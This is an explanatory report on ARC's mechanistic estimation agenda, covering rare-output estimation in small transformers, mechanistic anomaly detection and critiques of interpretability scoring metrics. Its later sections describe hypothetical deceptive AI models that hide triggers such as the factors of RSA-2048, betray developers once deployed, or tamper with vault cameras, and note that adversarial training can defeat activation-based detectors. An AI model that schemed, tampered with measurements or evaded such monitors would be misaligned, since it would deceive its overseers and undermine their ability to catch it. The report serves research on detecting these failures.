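Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on batches of examples. Cumulant propagation estimates the average loss over all inputs, and a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect this estimate. Gradient descent can therefore lower the estimate directly. ARC calls this mechanistic training.

Training on a mechanistic estimate of the loss is attractive, again, because it could account for rare events. Suppose a model has a dangerous behaviour with a very high loss, but the behaviour is so rare that it never occurs in training. Ordinary training then does nothing to prevent it. A good enough mechanistic estimate would include it, so gradient descent on that estimate could make the behaviour even rarer before it had ever occurred. ARC expects this to matter most if the behaviour could become more common once people use the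 model.

The researchers have so far demonstrated mechanistic training only in a small distillation experiment, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher had random weights and 16 neurons per layer, the student had 8 neurons per layer, and both had 4 hidden layers. Mechanistic distillation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. A likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins, and the method's guarantees cover only random weights. The experiment did not involve a rare danger, so it doesn't show that mechanistic training can remove one.

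The paper acknowledges that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models on such estimates in 2022. They used only means and covariances, and the tasks included recognising handwritten digits.

### Deeper networks and a public contest

ARC and AIcrowd run a contest that has tested the method's weakness on deep networks. In the first phase, held in the summer of 2026, contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. They could use any method, including sampling. ARC said beforehand that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

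jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the methods that contestants had published. The first edition of the census reports one contestant's finding that each doubling of depth increased the error of ARC's third-order method by a larger factor, first 3.1, then 7.9 and then 11.8, and that the method was unstable at depth 32. It also reports that a method using only first- and second-order cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of ordinary sampling at that depth. Another entrant, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes spending most of the effort on an analytic method because of a misread table that made it seem to be winning. Part of the difficulty is that an error in one layer's means passes to the next almost undiminished, so errors pile up over 32 layers.

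Team Puffi found a way to include fourth-order information with less computation, which reduced the error at the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. The remaining error was still nearly eight times the error from running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Mechanistic estimates were more useful when combined with sampling. Some contestants used them to identify neurons that were almost always off, so that their programs could skip those neurons. Team Puffi also used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to judge how unrepresentative its chosen inputs were and corrected the final average accordingly, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

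For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's experiments with 4 layers of 256 neurons. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the error should be far smaller in the new networks, although AIcrowd still expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

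The results of the first phase are evidence against ARC's expectation for deep networks of moderate width, but the phase lasted only weeks, and a better mechanistic algorithm may exist. ARC believes one can be found whose error does not grow with depth.

### Half-spaces and random products

Before it turned to MLPs, ARC solved the simpler problem of estimating the chance that a random point lies in all of *k* random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. This chance is also the chance that *k* ReLUs in the first layer of a random network are all on.

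A random point has an even chance of lying in any one half-space, so presuming independence gives a probability of 2⁻ᵏ that it lies in all k. The true probability depends on the angles between the boundaries. For example, if two half-spaces face directions 60° apart, a point lies in both with probability 1/3, not 1/4.

ARC's program starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies in the half-spaces one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, because otherwise the description would grow exponentially. The degree depends on the computation budget. In 100 dimensions, with as much computation as 10,000 sampling runs, the program uses polynomials of degree 2. At the end, it calculates the exact average of the last polynomial.

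ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other averages of products of many random factors. The program has to discard some information after each multiplication, before the effect of the later factors is known. Because the distribution of those factors is known, the program can keep the information that is likely to affect the final average most.

With this approach, ARC can estimate how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, where the puzzle is a long list of conditions of the form "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Each condition holds for 7/8 of all assignments, so the simplest estimate for 20 conditions is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7% of assignments. The program then corrects this estimate for variables that several conditions share. ARC reports that, up to logarithmic factors, it roughly matches or outperforms sampling on half-spaces and on these puzzles.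 It is further behind on the permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s. For tables of +1s and −1s, matching sampling is trivial because the terms in the sum are uncorrelated. ARC has released these results as working notes and hopes to write a full paper.

### An estimator without an explanation

In all these experiments, the program receives only the random weights, or the half-spaces or puzzle. The explanation π is empty because ARC holds that random weights contain no structure that needs pointing out. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the estimator's default assumptions. When there is no hidden structure, assuming that most quantities are unrelated and correcting for the most important relations can be more accurate than sampling.

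Experiments on networks with random weights provide no evidence that software can find an explanation or that a checker can make good use of one. They are also not relevant to whether people could trust an explanation that nobody has read. The theorems hold because a random procedure chose the weights, and training changes those weights. The same program would still return a number for a trained network, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

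ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a statement for a first case, called the base case, and then proves that if it holds in one case, it holds in the next. Networks with random weights are the base case because every network has random weights before training. The inductive step would be to update the estimator each time training changes the weights. ARC describes its result as only part of the base case, since the result does not cover deep or narrow networks. Random recurrent networks may be much harder because reusing the same weights at every step can produce structure even when those weights are random.

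ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. Cumulant propagation starts from bell curves and tracks the lowest-order departures from them. Training can make a few specific higher-order cumulants important, but there are too many higher-order cumulants for a program to track them all. At width 256, the table of fifth-order cumulants alone has about a trillion entries. ARC suspects that the explanation could serve as advice on which ones to track, and that software could revise the explanation after each training step.

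ARC also suggests that the advice could describe a more structured random process that might plausibly have produced the trained weights. The estimator would then treat the network as a typical product of that process. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, if a network began by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, a useful description might have to cover the scrambled values rather than the weights.

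ARC has come closest to the inductive step in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. It reported substantial progress on this case in November 2025. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because the trained weights may make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before the last activation function, with a polynomial in the inputs, and gives the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The coefficients fit within the permitted length of π if the number of hidden neurons exceeds the number of runs that sampling would need. ARC believes software could learn the coefficients while the network trains.

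To turn the coefficients into an average, the estimator still has to add up an infinite series. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was looking for ways to identify terms it could safely ignore.

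## Experiments on language models with rare outputs and unusual mechanisms

ARC wants to use explanations for two safety tasks. Low probability estimation is estimating how often a model does something too rare to find by sampling. Mechanistic anomaly detection is flagging an individual input where the model's output looks good for an unusual reason. Cumulant propagation can do a simple case of low probability estimation on networks with random weights. Researchers have also tried both tasks on trained language models, but with simpler methods that don't require explanations of the model.

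### Rare words from small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a test of low probability estimation for which they could measure the right answers. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. These models take a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a score to each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is always chosen as the next one, and the task is to estimate how often a particular token is chosen when the input is random.

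The inputs came from eight distributions. One produces random hexadecimal digits, another English words, and another fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In all eight, each random token is independent of the others, so the text is mostly nonsense. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss even the most common of these tokens.

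Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, suppose a model outputs a certain token whenever, and only when, it reads a trigger word that appears in one input in a million. If we sample from a distribution in which the trigger appears in half the inputs, the model will output the token in about 500 of 1,000 runs. The trigger is 500,000 times as common as it should be, so we divide the 500 outputs by 500,000. That leaves 0.001 outputs per 1,000 runs, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

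The hard part is finding a suitable distribution:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** works in batches of 256 inputs. After each batch, it calculates how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target token's score, and makes the helpful ones more likely in the next batch. It treats every position separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that wins only when the last two tokens match.
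- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it considers replacing one token, favouring replacements that should raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find an input that produces the target.

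Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) has four steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the final scores.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. One part is the amount in a single direction that matters a lot for the target, and the other is everything else.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, and combine every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
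4. Calculate the share of these for which the target would win. Sorting the first parts makes this fast.

If both parts contribute equally to the rare event, QLD needs about 10,000 samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million. If the event depends on one part alone, QLD does no better than ordinary sampling.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the target's score usually falls below the highest score and uses a bell curve to estimate how often that gap is zero.

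Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Because only the ratio matters, a tenfold error counts the same for a probability of 10⁻⁹ as for 10⁻⁵. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and many of the estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, which replaced the zeros with a small positive number. The average losses after this adjustment were:

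| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| The best single number for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The last row shows roughly how well ordinary sampling could do. Importance sampling performed best on all three models. MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

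### Searching for examples

The methods that did best use importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to produce the rare output. They use no explanation, and their estimate is zero if they find no input that works. They therefore share the main weakness of testing, in which people also search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Training a model to lower such an estimate is also much like adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them.

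An estimate based on structure could succeed where a search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. However, their experiment included no such case, and searching worked better in the cases it did include.

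QLD is the closest of the four methods to what ARC wants, because it relies on the presumption of independence. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved at first, then levelled off and still performed worse than importance sampling. The two parts of the activations must therefore be related in ways that QLD ignores. A heuristic estimator could correct for this if it were given an explanation that described the relation, but QLD cannot take an explanation as input.

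### The same test with different scoring

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and got a different ranking. They objected that Wu and Hilton's adjustment requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their scoring method uses the unadjusted estimates and gives a large but finite loss to an estimate of zero. It also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. They also fixed a bug in QLD, which improved its results.

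They also introduced a method that starts with 2,000 recorded sets of activations. It keeps the 40% that bring the target closest to winning, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and randomly shifts the copies within a range that looks plausible for the model. It repeats this until the target wins. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so 20 rounds would give a probability of about 1 in 91 million.

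For the four-layer model, the average losses were:

| Method | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu's method | 28 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| MHIS | 380 | about 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 707 | about 538,000 |

(Losses are comparable only within a column.)

Importance sampling came last because it often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD usually overestimates, which is an advantage when underestimates would do more harm. A developer worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer QLD, even though the new method is less biased. The new method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

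These results make activation extrapolation look better than it did in 2024, but they don't show that explanations help. Both QLD and the new method estimate what rare activations look like from a sample of common ones, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids. If a hidden trigger produced activations unlike any in the sample, both methods could miss it. The new method can also drift to activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, and they have not tested the method on models larger than these small transformers.

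Outputting a single token is also very different from causing a catastrophe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more realistic problem of estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question many times. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples its answers, and weights them to match the original model. This needs far fewer samples than running the original, but it is importance sampling again.

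### Estimates lost in the noise

ARC hopes that testers will only have to describe a distribution of inputs broad enough to include a catastrophic one, without having to find that input themselves. An estimator would then find the risk. In a talk, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A distribution that covered many possible dates would include that trigger.

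Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, objects that a deceptive model could choose a trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, that is practically absent from any distribution people could write down. Random numbers of the right length would include a factor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be tiny. The approximation errors in any real estimate would be far larger, and training against that estimate would be unlikely to remove the behaviour.

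ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a partial answer, arguing that the estimates don't have to be very accurate. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident. A deceptive model would produce one on purpose whenever it mistook a test for the real world, so even rare mistakes would give it a much higher rate of such plans than a harmless model. But a deceptive model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before acting can check them by multiplying, so it would almost never make this mistake. ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated method for this case, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

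Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate the probabilities that matter. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending in a great many unlikely ways, and he can't see how a program could add up all their probabilities. ARC usually replies that an estimator only has to know the probability as well as the model does, but he could never work out what that meant. If it refers to a scheming model's own belief about how likely its trigger is, the task is to extract a belief that the model is hiding, and he doesn't see how tracking distributions through a network would help.

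Another problem is that some of the relevant facts are not in the network. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. These traits may well occur together in real prompts, but the model may not have learned that correlation. ARC again replies that an estimator only has to match the model. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but concludes that the estimates would then do little to help predict how often a model will misbehave in practice. He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, because training only has to lower the estimate.

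### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids the need to estimate a rate, because it judges one output at a time. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owners want to know whether the model expects the diamond to stay in the vault or expects somebody to tamper with the cameras. The proposal has three steps:

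1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is known to be there.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear in these cases. Roughly, it might be that the cameras record light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same.
3. When the model predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear, check whether π accounts for the prediction.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so π no longer explains the picture and the checker raises an alarm. This works without anyone having to anticipate the trick or read π.

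This method detects unusual processing, whereas most anomaly detectors detect unusual inputs. It should therefore flag an ordinary-looking input that the model processes strangely, but not a strange input that the model processes normally.

A real explanation would contain many reasons, and some might involve tampering that slipped into the training cases. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. The checker raises an alarm if it can delete reasons from the explanation so that the rest still account for at least 1 − ε of the training cases but not for the new one.

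For example, suppose that ε is 0.1% and the diamond appears on camera for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% |
| A guard stopped a thief | 4.99% |
| Somebody tampered with the cameras | 0.01% |

If the explanation leaves out tampering, it still accounts for 99.99% of cases, so the checker flags any new case that depends on tampering. If it leaves out the guard, it accounts for only 95.01%, which is too little, so the checker accepts cases in which a guard stops a thief. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.05% of the training cases, the checker would also flag new cases in which a guard succeeds.

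### False alarms

ARC recognised from the start that a checker that flags every new reason will also flag an AI that protects the diamond in a new way. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected false alarms all the time, even when a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought only outlandish events would cause them.

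ARC's main idea for telling camera tampering apart from honest protection of the diamond is that tampering is fragile. If the AI tampers with two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond, removing half of its actions may let a thief in, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out that it fails if the robber also tampers with cameras. An honest AI that defends both cameras would look like it was tampering, because removing half of its actions would leave one camera unprotected. He also never saw a concrete proposal for how explanations would help with this.

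Deceptive alignment raises the opposite worry, because a deceptive model might act against its developers for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power. With a broad definition of "the usual reason", the checker could miss the betrayal, but a narrow definition would cause many false alarms.

A fast program may also be unable to tell some mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails within a few tries. But a few non-prime numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for every *a*. The test goes through the same steps for these numbers as for primes, so inspecting its calculation might not reveal why a number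 passed.

In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. The researcher could not say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was mostly on hold while ARC tried to understand why models perform well.

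### Detectors for quirky models

Because researchers have no way to produce π, they have tested simpler detectors. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created test cases that resemble the vault. Some are stories with questions about what happened and a measurement that may be wrong. A detector can learn from trusted cases, where the measurement is known to be right, and then has to identify false measurements in new cases. Roger and colleagues suspect that tampering is easier to detect than other things a model might know and not reveal, because real and faked successes may differ in structure. This argument requires several measurements, or one detailed measurement such as a video, and they call it quite speculative.

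EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has tested a wider range of detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned Bob or one of 15 others. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to recognise Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names.

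Most of the detectors measured how far the model's activations were from those on the trusted questions. Johnston and colleagues scored them by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector finds a random Bob-like case more suspicious than a random Alice-like one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the detectors for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
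|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but was unreliable for everything else. Across all tasks, the best detector given only trusted examples scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. If suspicion ratings for normal and anomalous answers follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with a score of 0.85 that catches 90% of the anomalies also flags about 43% of the normal answers. Detectors also given unlabelled test cases did better, with top scores of 0.94 and 0.79, but a developer who has to catch the first catastrophe would not have such cases.

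The detectors may also have responded to something simpler than the model's reasoning. In an earlier version of the task, the only names were Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt didn't mention Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got worse or stayed about the same on all but one task. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging and reports that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained the detectors' performance well. Other researchers have shown that adversarial training can defeat detectors that rely on activations.

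Some of the detectors came a little closer to examining mechanisms by estimating how much each attention head affected the answer and looking for unusual patterns in these effects. They did worse overall than detectors that used only activations, but in some cases they did slightly better than chance where the others failed. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.

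None of the experiments on rare tokens or quirky models gave a checker an explanation of how the network works. Importance sampling tests chosen inputs, and nearly all the other methods use statistics of activations. The partial exceptions are QLD, which uses the model's output weights to work out which activations make the model output a given token, and the detectors that estimate the effects of attention heads. The experiments set a standard for explanations to beat but provide almost no evidence about whether explanations could beat it.

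## Tests of whether automatic scores reject wrong explanations

In much interpretability research, programs already grade explanations of language models. Most of these programs return a score, not a proved bound or an estimate of how the network behaves. Software that searches for explanations will keep whatever scores well, so wrong and empty explanations must score low. No one appears to have measured how often they score low. The evidence consists of individual cases, some invented and some from real networks, in which a false or empty explanation scored well. For each case, we can ask whether a stricter check would have exposed the mistake. Such checks include proving a compact bound on the network's performance and comparing what the explanation implies with the results of running the network on random inputs.

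### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), was an early attempt at a general score. The explanation is a small diagram of steps, each matched to a part of the network. A program uses the diagram to work out which activations it should be able to swap without harming performance, then swaps them all at once.

For example, suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D checks whether either test succeeded, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the program can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. It can replace C's activation with one from any input. A score of 100% means the network does as well after the swaps as before,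 and 0% means it does as badly as if someone had shuffled the right answers.

Redwood Research was interested in explanations checked by programs partly because a program could use them even if no person or AI understood them. It tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first claim was about which attention heads matter and what they check, and the other two were about how those heads get their information. The first and second claims together scored 88%, the first and third scored 84%, and all three scored 72%. A simple explanation of how another small model continues repeated phrases scored 35%. The researchers raised this to 86%, partly by changing the explanation to let information flow along more paths.

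More specific explanations tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. An explanation with only one step, "the network turns its input into its output", permits no swaps and scores 100%. Requiring a compact proof would show that this explanation is empty, because the checker would have to run the network on every input. Comparing it with sampling that uses the same amount of compute would also show this, because the explanation gives an estimator no information beyond the individual runs.

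### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing can also give full marks to an explanation that is false. Suppose that a network adds up four numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, with equal probability. The network has a flaw that makes its answer 2 too high. For 4, 9, 6, 1 it gives 22 instead of 20, so its error is always 2. Now suppose that someone proposes that the network ignores the last number. The program tests this by replacing the last number with one from a random input:

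| Replacement | Share of cases | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | 2 |
| −1 in place of +1 | 25% | 0 |
| +1 in place of −1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%.

A proof would not show that this explanation is false, but it would limit how much the explanation could mislead. If a checker can use only the fact that the last number adds between −1 and +1 to the network's answer, the worst-case error is 4 when the last number is −1 and 2 when it is +1. The checker can therefore prove that the average error is at most 3. This bound is true but looser than the exact figure of 2 that the correct explanation gives.

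Comparing the average error after the swaps with the network's real error, estimated by sampling, would help only if done separately for each value of the last number. Overall, both errors are 2. When the last number is +1, the average error after the swaps is 1, and when it is −1, the average is 3, but the real error is 2 in both cases. Testing altered copies of the network, as in ARC's challenge on the 432-parameter network, would also work. In a copy without the flaw, the real error would be 0 and the error after the swaps would be 1.

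A program could instead check whether each swap changes the network's answer. This would expose the mistake immediately, but it would also penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise that makes no difference on average.

Similar problems can arise in real networks. Redwood Research describes networks that use a rule of thumb and other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those parts only do harm. An explanation that leaves them out makes the network look better than it is, which can hide that the explanation also leaves out something useful.

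Swapping can also break a harmful correlation. If two sources of noise each have a variance of 1 and always move together, their sum has a variance of 4. Swapping them separately makes them independent and reduces the variance of the sum to 2, so an explanation that omits the correlation can get a better score.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to the explanation, choosing those that change the score most. This would not help in the addition example, because adding the missing detail leaves the average error at 2.

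The program can also only test an explanation on the data it has. If a hidden common cause never occurs in that data, an explanation of the catastrophe detector could omit it without getting a lower score. Sampling would also miss the cause, but a proof would have to allow for it.

A few months after publication, one of the method's developers said of scores like these, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, an author still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but said the team had given up interpretability research because of the poor scores. The author now recommends judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting measurement tampering.

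### Causal abstraction and flexible mappings

In causal abstraction, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for its steps inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a network receives four items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. For A, A, B, B both pairs match, so the answer is yes. If we replace the result of the left check with the result from an input that starts with A, C, the algorithm's answer changes to no. We make the same change in the network by replacing the activations that are supposed to represent the left check with those from the other input. The score is the share of such changes after which the network and the algorithm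 give the same answer.

Networks rarely keep each step in its own neurons, so the program maps the activations into another form, makes the replacement there and maps the result back. Researchers usually restrict this mapping to linear operations such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more flexible mappings, including a second neural network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between algorithm and network is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that some pattern of activations in each layer would produce each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. A flexible enough mapping can then compute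 the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and set activations that make the network give the required answer, so the algorithm can match even if the network doesn't use it.

Sutter and colleagues got high scores even for networks that could not do the task. A small MLP with random weights scored over 80% on the matching-pairs task. They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The algorithm for this task has one internal step, which determines whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Models with 31 million to 410 million weights scored 100% before any training. The two smallest never learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but its score with the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout.

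Either stricter check would have rejected the explanation of the untrained models. If these models used the algorithm, they would pick the right name, and a few runs show that they don't. There could also be no valid proof that the models are accurate, because they aren't.

Explanations of a network that has learned the task are harder to judge, because the network's accuracy is consistent with every correct algorithm. A compact proof might still help if the mapping between network and algorithm counted as part of the proof, since a mapping that performs the computation itself would make the proof longer. Surprise accounting would likewise count the bits in the mapping.

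When the mappings were restricted to linear ones, the score followed the largest model's real performance much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify that restriction in general, because networks may store some information non-linearly. Even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Testing on new kinds of input was more informative, because the score was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit the mapping. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but it does not show that a program can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs.

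### Scores for circuits

Another common score measures how well a circuit works without the rest of the network. The best-known example comes from a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences with the right name. The researchers who found the circuit replaced the activations outside it with averages from other sentences, and the model still favored the right name over the wrong one 87% as strongly as the full model did.

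Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this figure depends heavily on the details of the test:

- Replacing the signals on individual connections, instead of the whole output of each component, gave a median score well over 100%. This version best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it.
- Using activations from single random sentences instead of averages lowered the score.
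- Replacing activations at every position in the sentence also lowered it.
- Calculating the averages from more sentences raised it.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one sentence and 1 point on another, while the circuit does so by 2 points on both. The circuit's average margin is 80% of the model's. But if we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original researchers used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

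An average score can also hide large differences between sentences. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same procedure. The differences matter because different procedures can test different claims. They studied a tiny transformer built from a known program to report what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input therefore has no effect, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing the activations with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection looks essential.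 Three programs for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network because they used one kind of replacement while the official answer assumed the other. When both used the same kind, all three programs could recover the circuit perfectly.

Published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

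Comparing the circuit with the full model on one random sentence at a time would reveal failures that don't show up in the average. Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues go further by covering every input in a region. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that the circuit and the model agree for a range of replacement activations, but someone still has to choose that range.

### Several explanations with perfect scores

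Neither check helps when incompatible explanations all reproduce the network's output exactly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its answers without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent accounts of what its neurons compute. They also used causal abstraction to test two different algorithms. Both scored 100%, and each fitted several places in the network.

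Hadad and colleagues give an example that we can check by hand. Six components each compute something from two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the network combines their outputs by XOR:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₂ |
| 2 and 3 | *x*₁ |
| 4 and 5 | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ |
| 6 | Always 0 |

The combined output is always *x*₂. Component 1 alone gives the same result, and so do components 2 and 4 together, although the two circuits share no components. Of the 64 possible selections of components, 16 give the right output for every input. All 16 could be proved to do so, and testing them on sampled inputs would never reveal a difference.

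Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that different explanations can get perfect scores. One option is to require only that an explanation makes correct predictions or helps people control the network. A developer who wants a failure rate could use any explanation that leads to a valid bound. Mechanistic anomaly detection requires more, because it depends on which mechanism counts as the usual one, so two explanations with perfect scores could lead to different alarms.

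### Descriptions of features

The most automated scores are for short descriptions of what individual parts of a model respond to. These parts can be neurons, or features found by a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but usually describes only one layer. One language model writes a description, such as "names of rivers", based on texts that strongly activate a feature. A judge, usually also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the score is the share of correct predictions.

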